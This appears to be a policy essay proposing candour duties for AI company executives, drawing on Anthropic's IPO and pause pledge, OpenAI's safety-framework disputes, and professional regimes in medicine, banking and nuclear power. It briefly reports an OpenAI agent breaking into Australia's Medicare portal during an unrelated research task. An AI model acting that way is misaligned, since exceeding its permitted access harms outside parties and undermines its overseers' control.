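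Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, raising what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record $81.3 billion. If a falsehood came to light and the shares fell to $73, the buyers could claim up to $9.8 billion, nearly 10,000 times SB 53's maximum fine. The company could reduce that sum by showing that something else caused the fall. Because the law measures the loss from the offer price, investors would get no damages under this rule if the shares fell from the first day's opening price of $111.50 to $83.

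Nobody in government vouches for the contents of Anthropic's prospectus. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. SEC staff review such filings and ask questions, but they do not test AI models.

After the listing, the chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's system for getting important information to the people who write the report. Anthropic's first certified report will probably be its annual report for 2026. A separate criminal law requires them to certify that each report meets the SEC's requirements and presents the company's finances fairly. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate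 under that law faces up to $5 million in fines and up to 20 years in prison.

These are the strongest penalties for dishonesty an AI executive is likely to face, but they are designed to protect investors. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A break-in at a foreign government's statistics website that exposed no patients' records might not be material for a company worth more than $1 trillion. A 2023 SEC rule gives listed companies four business days to report a material cybersecurity incident, but it concerns attacks on the company's own systems and data. SB 53 has the opposite limitation, because it does not count a fall in share prices as damage. An incident that does moderate harm to outsiders and hardly any to shareholders can therefore fall outside both securities law and SB 53.

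A stock market listing makes it legally riskier for a company to present a past event as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, which had warned that security problems could harm its business without revealing that it had already found one. A listed AI developer would run the same risk if it warned that its models "could" break into other companies' systems when they had already done so, provided the break-ins were material.

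Listing its shares can also make a company say less for a while. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about its prospectus, citing the "quiet period" rules that restrict what a company may say while it is selling shares. Those rules are meant to stop companies from promoting their shares outside the prospectus, and they do not excuse withholding an incident report from a government.

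OpenAI's decision to wait before going public postpones most of the disclosure that a listing would require. As Marketplace points out, a private company does not have to report constantly to shareholders. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025 and still has to raise money, and the ban on defrauding investors also applies to private share sales. But large private investors can demand information in confidence, whereas the public learns only what OpenAI chooses to publish or other laws require. If safety is the real reason for waiting, as Altman says, OpenAI could publish the safety disclosures that a listed company would have to make.

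### When a company changes its promises

Developers have made many voluntary promises, and they have to change some of them as they learn more. A revision is honest if the company announces it before relying on it, shows the old wording beside the new, gives the real reason, and stops taking credit for the old promise.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The revision was honest in that Anthropic published it and gave a serious reason, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

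But the reason also shows how weak the original pledge was. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company behind its competitors, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. If it already thought it might not pause while they continued, it should have included that condition from the start, because some people probably joined the company or trusted it partly because of the pledge.

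Dario Amodei's listing-day promise to take "as long as is necessary" sounds much like the old pledge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the promise covers both training and deployment, and that Amodei said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. According to thezvi, however, Anthropic treats slowing frontier development in its prospectus as something the whole industry must do together, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI.

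These statements are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic will test each model thoroughly. They conflict if a competitor is close behind and Anthropic is not yet confident that its next model is safe. Amodei's promise implies that the company would then wait, but the February policy, unless Anthropic has changed it since, would let it continue. Anthropic should say which one applies, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Investors who sued over the speech alone would probably fail, since judges tend to treat broad statements of good intentions as too vague to mislead anyone.

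OpenAI handled a smaller promise much worse. From its early years, it said in its tax filings that anyone could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy on request. When WIRED asked for them in December 2023, OpenAI supplied only a limited financial statement. It said that its practice since 2022 had been not to distribute other internal documents, in line with industry standards. Other companies' secrecy is a weak reason for withdrawing an offer that OpenAI had made to distinguish itself from them. People outside the company learned of the change only when WIRED asked, just after Altman's dismissal had made those documents unusually important.

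A company can also change a promise by reinterpreting it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards described in its own safety framework. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in such models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required the safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

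OpenAI may well have always meant that, but a company that clarifies an ambiguous rule on the day the rule would have delayed a release can't expect outsiders to take its word for it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires developers to do little more than choose a safety plan and "communicate honestly about it". That is a fair summary, so it matters a great deal that these clarifications are honest.

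SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification. It therefore appears to let a company loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day, and disclose and justify the change four weeks later. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring that a weaker framework take effect only when the company publishes it, and not apply to any model whose final safety tests have already begun. A developer that finds a real mistake in its framework could still ask the state for a quick exemption.

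Regulators can sometimes penalise a company for breaking a promise to consumers. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, then a record civil penalty, to settle Federal Trade Commission charges over the privacy of people using Apple's Safari browser. But Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", was too vague to enforce in court. Specific promises are easier to enforce, which may be why companies are often least specific about their most ambitious promises.

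### What developers may keep secret

Some secrecy is necessary. An incident report that explains how a model got into a server would help criminals until the owner fixes the weakness, and a detailed account of how a developer trained the model would help its competitors. SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers that do so must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports to the state are exempt from public records requests.

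These exceptions are sensible if they protect methods rather than embarrassing facts. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that one of its models had broken into the Medicare portal, and doing so would have revealed nothing about how it trains models. It also had no security reason to keep the weakness from the agency that had to repair it. It was reasonable to delay telling the public until the repair was finished, but not until the company or the government was ready for the publicity. Information Age reports that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

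Competition is the weaker excuse for withholding information. A developer that voluntarily reports an incident may lose customers to one that hides a worse incident, but requiring every developer to report removes much of that disadvantage. This may be one reason OpenAI now supports such a requirement.

Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Because there are only five leading developers, readers either can guess which company had an incident or will learn too little to judge any of them. After a year or so, the state could name the companies and still leave out the technical details.

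California may soon revise its rules. On 18 November it published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

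One of those co-authors is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Anthropic trustee. His part in choosing the directors of a developer that the law regulates is an institutional conflict of interest. Officials who use the report should take it into account, as they would if a developer's director had helped write it.

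## Applying professional standards to AI executives and directors

Fining a developer does little to stop an executive who has misled people from taking the same job elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour, Microsoft offered him a job within three days. No outside body had the power to investigate the accusation and either clear him or bar him from running another AI developer. Doctors and senior bankers accused of misleading people answer to bodies with comparable powers over their professions.

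Unlike a company's code of conduct, a professional duty binds people whoever employs them and outranks their employer's orders. An outside body enforces it and can exclude people from the work. If a hospital manager tells a surgeon to hide a mistake from a patient, the surgeon must refuse, and could lose the right to practise by obeying. An AI executive who gets a similar order can cite only a code that the company wrote and can change.

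### Voluntary codes in computing and engineering

Nobody needs a licence to run a frontier developer, sit on its board or approve a release, but several professional societies have codes that would cover these jobs. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires its members to disclose a system's limitations and to report signs of risks that might result in harm. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) requires prompt disclosure of anything that might endanger the public. America's National Society of Professional Engineers goes further by requiring engineers to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement and this endangers life or property.

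An executive who followed these codes would rarely mislead a board. But the ACM and the IEEE can at most expel a member, and an AI executive can work without joining either. American states license some engineers, but software engineers have shown little interest in being licensed. The national council that sets the licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it in its first five sittings.

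### Candour in medicine

Medicine, finance and nuclear power all have candour rules that bind individuals, and the UK Parliament is considering one for public officials.

| Who is bound | Duty | Trigger | Enforcer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctors | Be open with patients, employers and regulators | Care that caused harm or distress, or could have | General Medical Council and a separate tribunal | Suspension or removal from the register |
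| Senior managers of UK banks | Be open with regulators and volunteer information | Anything of which the regulator would reasonably expect notice | Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority | Fines and bans from senior jobs |
| Directors and responsible officers of US nuclear companies | Report serious defects and safety violations | Information reasonably indicating a substantial safety hazard | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines for knowing failures |
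| UK public officials (a bill) | Volunteer relevant information and correct errors | An official inquiry or investigation | Criminal courts | Up to two years in prison |

Healthcare organisations in England have also had a duty of candour since 2014. After an incident that appears to have caused a patient significant harm, a hospital must tell the patient or family in person, give a true account of what it knows, apologise, and follow up in writing. The maximum fine for failing to do so is only £2,500. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court fined a hospital trust in Plymouth £1,600 plus costs.

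A tribunal can end a doctor's career, and it can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months while an investigation continues. These rules don't cover hospital managers who have no clinical licence. Hospitals must check that their directors are fit for the job, which leaves enforcement largely to the employer. In July 2025 the UK government announced plans to bar managers who silence whistleblowers from senior jobs in the National Health Service. AI executives are in much the same position as hospital managers without a clinical licence, since they supervise technical staff but don't belong to a regulated profession.

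The best-known evidence that candour need not be ruinously expensive comes from the University of Michigan's health system. From 2001 it investigated injuries promptly and told patients what it had found. It apologised and offered compensation for poor care, but if the care had been reasonable, it explained why and was prepared to defend itself in court.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts, a drop of about 36%, after the program began. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, about 65%, and the cost of claims also fell.

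The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The health system also employed its doctors and insured itself, which made it easier to admit fault and pay quickly. A later study compared four Massachusetts hospitals with others and found improvements at some of the four and no worsening of liability at any of them. The evidence supports only the claim that hospitals can admit mistakes without a surge in lawsuits. This may not hold for an AI developer whose mistake injures thousands of people at once.

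### Senior managers in finance and the Staley case

After the financial crisis of 2008, British politicians complained that regulators could rarely hold individuals responsible for a bank's failures. The senior managers regime began in 2016 in response. Regulators must approve people before they take the top jobs at a bank, including the chair and the heads of the main board committees. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. A bank that hires a senior manager must ask previous employers for references covering six years, so misconduct at one bank is harder to hide from the next.

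The regime's best-known candour case concerned Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Barclays about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays replied in a letter, approved by Staley, that the two did not have a close relationship and that their contact had ended well before he joined the bank. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. They had also been in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

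Staley challenged the FCA's decision to fine and ban him, and lost on 26 June 2025. Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) explains that he had broken three rules, which required him to act with integrity, to be open and cooperative with regulators, and to disclose what they would reasonably expect to know. The tribunal found that he had approved a letter from his employer, a bank, knowing it was inaccurate. It did not matter that the bank had sent it. The official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) describes the issue as his failure to correct the letter's inaccurate statements. An AI chief executive who let a misleading safety report go to a government would be in a similar position.

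Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025) notes that the ban covers senior roles at any regulated firm. Staley therefore cannot avoid it by joining another bank. The deadline for an appeal passed in July 2025 without one.

The ban probably matters more than the fine, which the tribunal cut from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had withheld deferred shares from him. Barclays put the pay and shares he lost at £17.8 million, about sixteen times the fine. A fine of that size, about $1.5 million, would matter even less to an AI founder. A one-cent move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Dario Amodei's holding by nearly $2.5 million.

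Staley's case also shows how slow such enforcement can be. More than five and a half years passed between the letter and the tribunal's ruling, during which OpenAI went from GPT-2 to o3. The case was unusually easy to prove, because Staley knew whether Epstein was his friend and hundreds of emails contradicted the letter. An executive accused of hiding a safety problem could more plausibly say that the test results were open to interpretation.

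### Complete and accurate information in nuclear power

The American rule 10 CFR 50.9 requires everything a nuclear operator tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The operator must also volunteer, within two working days, any information it identifies as having a significant implication for public safety.

An operator breaks the second duty only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so a company can avoid having to report a warning by not looking at it closely. A separate law partly closes this loophole by requiring individual directors and responsible officers to report serious defects when the information "reasonably" indicates a hazard. Another NRC rule forbids employees to deliberately give their own company false or incomplete information about facts that matter to the regulator. Few rules elsewhere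 deal so directly with misleading one's own employer.

In late 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an incomplete and inaccurate account of earlier inspections and persuaded it to let the plant postpone a safety inspection by about six weeks. When workers examined the reactor in early 2002, they found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. The NRC proposed a record fine of $5.45 million in 2005, and the company paid another $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution.

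The operator had a strong commercial reason to keep the plant running, just as a developer has a reason to keep to a launch date. The NRC had an appropriate rule on information and the power to close the plant, but it relied on the operator's description of inspections that NRC staff had not carried out themselves.

### Britain's bill for public officials

The rules above cover particular industries, but the UK's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would create a broader duty of candour for public authorities and officials. It is known informally as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 crush at a Sheffield football stadium that killed 97 Liverpool fans. Police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters. Capsticks' *Hillsborough Law Bill* says this would be the first statutory duty of candour to carry criminal penalties for individuals.

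The UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* has unusually practical wording. It would require officials to tell an inquiry that they have relevant information, point out anything likely to be particularly significant, and correct earlier errors and omissions. They would have to act quickly and "without favour to their own, or another person's, position". An official who intends to impede an inquiry, or in some cases is reckless about doing so, would face up to two years in prison.

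Except in inquiries, the bill mostly relies on employers to enforce candour. Public authorities would have to adopt codes of conduct that include a duty of candour. According to the UK government's *Duty of Candour Fact Sheet*, they must also set out the consequences for staff who break the code, which can include a finding of gross misconduct. A separate offence of misleading the public covers serious dishonesty by officials but not by private companies.

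The candour duty can still apply to a private company if it has health and safety responsibilities connected to an incident, or if its work under a direct contract with a public authority significantly affects the public. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* quotes the official example of a software supplier whose defective product harms people. A developer that supplied a faulty AI system to British hospitals might therefore have to be candid with an inquiry. If one of its agents broke into a hospital's website during an unrelated research task, as an OpenAI agent did to Medicare's website in Australia, the duty would probably not apply because the developer had no contract for that work.

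The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a dispute over whether it should cover the intelligence services. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reports that the government agreed to include them, with a secure process for sensitive information. This is a useful precedent for AI developers, which could send trade secrets to an inquiry in confidence instead of claiming an exemption. The bill passed its second reading in the House of Lords on 1 September and went to committee for detailed scrutiny. Weightmans, in *Hillsborough Law*, expects it to become law in late 2026 or early 2027.

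### Five draft rules for AI executives

The following rules combine the most useful parts of these models. They would apply to a developer's directors, its senior executives, and anyone else who can approve or delay a release. "Overseers" means the board, the safety committee, and any regulator with power over the decision.

1. **Volunteer what matters.** Tell overseers anything they would reasonably want to know before a decision, in time for them to use it, and point out what is most important.
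2. **Correct the record.** If you learn that you or your company has given overseers wrong or incomplete information, correct it within 24 hours, and before they next rely on it.
3. **Set your own position aside.** Declare any personal stake in the decision, and never withhold, delay or soften information to protect your money, job or reputation.
4. **Leave other people free to speak.** Do not pressure or reward anyone to hide information from overseers, and refuse any instruction to do so yourself.
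5. **Keep records and answer for them.** Record what you learned, when you learned it and whom you told, and answer the enforcing body's questions even after you change jobs.

The first rule combines the British bankers' duty to disclose with the Hillsborough bill's duty to highlight important facts. Its test is what a reasonable overseer would want to know, which avoids the loophole in the nuclear rule. The second rule comes from the bill and the Staley case, and the third extends the bill's ban on favouring one's own position. The fourth has some precedent in medicine and banking. Doctors' guidance forbids them to stop colleagues from raising concerns, and in 2018 the FCA and another regulator fined Staley £642,430 over his response to a whistleblower's letter.

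The other duties are hard to enforce without record-keeping. Major argues in *Hillsborough Law update* that a duty of candour works only if the evidence already exists. He runs a company that sells incident-management software, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but Staley's emails support it.

### The day before a release vote

Suppose a developer's directors will vote at 10 a.m. on Wednesday on whether to release a model. The papers they received the previous week include the company's own result of 12% on the hacking tasks described earlier, below its 20% threshold for extra safeguards. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, an outside evaluator emails the chief executive a preliminary result of 34%. She thinks the evaluator allowed the model too many attempts. The company has promised to deliver the model to large customers on Thursday. She also owns 3% of the company, so she has a personal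 stake in a quick release.

She has to tell the directors the result that evening. A short message would do, with the 34% figure beside the 20% threshold, a warning that the result is preliminary, and her reasons for doubting it. If she adds the evaluator's report to a 400-page file at midnight without comment, she breaks the first rule, because the directors are unlikely to find the result in time.

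The second rule applies even though the board papers were correct when the company sent them, because they are now incomplete and the directors are about to rely on them. The company's lawyers may advise her to wait until the evaluator has checked the figure, but if the vote goes ahead on Wednesday, she must tell the directors anyway.

She can ask the evaluator to check for errors, but she can't ask it to withdraw the email until Thursday, or hint that a more helpful evaluator would get next year's work. If she forwards the email to the head of safety, she still has to make sure the directors receive the result.

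The harder case is one in which the evaluator phones to say that it has "some concerns" and she avoids asking what they are. Under the draft rules she must either find out or tell the directors that the evaluator has concerns she has not looked into. But if nobody recorded the call, a tribunal would have to choose between her account and the evaluator's. The evaluator should therefore send unfavourable results to the safety committee as well as to management, which would also make it pointless for her to hide them.

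These rules do not require her to cancel the launch. The directors could read her message, agree that the test was unfair and approve the release on Wednesday morning. If the model later caused harm, she would still have followed the rules. The rules make a danger harder to hide without making the directors any better at judging it.

### Who could enforce the rules

A developer could start by writing the rules into employment contracts. An executive who broke them would lose unvested shares, and the company would have to disclose the finding to any future employer that asked. The Barclays example suggests that losing shares can hurt more than an official fine. But these contracts depend on the board to enforce them, and Musk and Zuckerberg have the votes to replace their boards.

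Under American securities law, courts can already bar people who have defrauded investors from serving as directors or officers of listed companies. This power is too narrow for AI, because misleading a safety committee would seldom count as securities fraud. Regulators may also hesitate to remove a founder whom investors value, as Musk's case suggests. In 2018 he settled SEC charges over his claim that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for three years, but remained chief executive.

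An industry body with government supervision could do more. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Developers would at first share models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Industry would probably provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

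Hassabis's proposal quickly won support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Altman and Musk praised it and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan three days after Hassabis published his.

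Hassabis borrowed only part of FINRA's design. FINRA licenses individual brokers, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) points out, and can bar them. A broker who ignores its request for information can expect to lose the right to work in the industry. Hassabis's proposed body would test models, but it would not license executives, including Hassabis himself. His only suggestion about people, listed as a best practice, is that developers should vet "key personnel".

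Adding people to the plan would be fairly cheap. If each of the five leading developers registered 20 directors and executives, the body would supervise 100 people, while FINRA supervises more than 600,000. The body could publish the register, investigate breaches, and suspend or bar people from approving the training or release of frontier models. Congress would need to give its decisions legal force, and a government agency should review serious penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, so an AI body that imposed serious penalties without prior review would invite a legal challenge.

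Amodei has proposed a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from the start. Altman has proposed an American-led international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. A federal agency could enforce rules for individuals most easily, because it would not depend on the industry for its board or its money. Enforcement would be hardest for an international body, since governments are unlikely to let foreigners decide who may run their most valuable companies.

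### Objections to a licensed profession

Medicine and engineering had long-established methods before governments licensed their practitioners. AI has no such body of practice, and competent evaluators still disagree about something as basic as how many attempts to allow a model. This is a good reason not to license AI executives for technical competence yet, but a much weaker objection to rules about candour. The chief executive in the example can tell the directors that the two tests gave conflicting results without knowing which test is right.

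Capture is a more serious problem. Axios notes that the largest developers already have the lawyers and technical staff to complete a complicated certification process, and that critics fear rules that entrench those companies. The five conduct rules would cost a start-up far less than 30 days of outside tests. The bigger danger is that rivals could use the disciplinary process against each other, since a ban on Altman would be worth billions to Anthropic's shareholders. Nobody who works for a developer or owns shares in one should sit on a panel that hears a case. British medical regulation is a useful precedent, because the body that investigates doctors does not decide whether to strike them off.

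Personal penalties can also fall on the wrong person. After the Davis-Besse affair, juries convicted an engineer and an engineering manager of concealing information from the NRC, but prosecutors charged no senior executives, and the engineer's supporters called him a scapegoat. An AI developer could similarly blame a tester for a board paper that the chief executive had approved. Written statements of responsibilities, like those in British banking, would make this harder by naming in advance who must give the board its safety information. These statements create paperwork, and the British government has proposed halving the banking regime's administrative burden, but a register of 100 people would need far less paperwork than that regime.

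Fear of punishment can make people say and write less. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor in England, was convicted of manslaughter in 2015 after a six-year-old boy died in an understaffed hospital. A tribunal suspended her, but the General Medical Council went to court and had her struck off. She won reinstatement on appeal in 2018, but by then many doctors feared that their own written reflections on mistakes could be used as evidence against them. AI staff could easily react the same way.

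In American aviation, pilots who unintentionally break a safety rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it to a confidential system within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A professional body for AI executives could similarly promise not to punish an honest mistake that an executive corrects within 24 hours, and keep bans for people who deliberately mislead overseers or knowingly leave an error uncorrected. An executive who had made an honest mistake would then be safer reporting it than hiding it. Someone who had lied from the start would still have a reason to stay silent, so the body would also need evidence from staff and outside evaluators.
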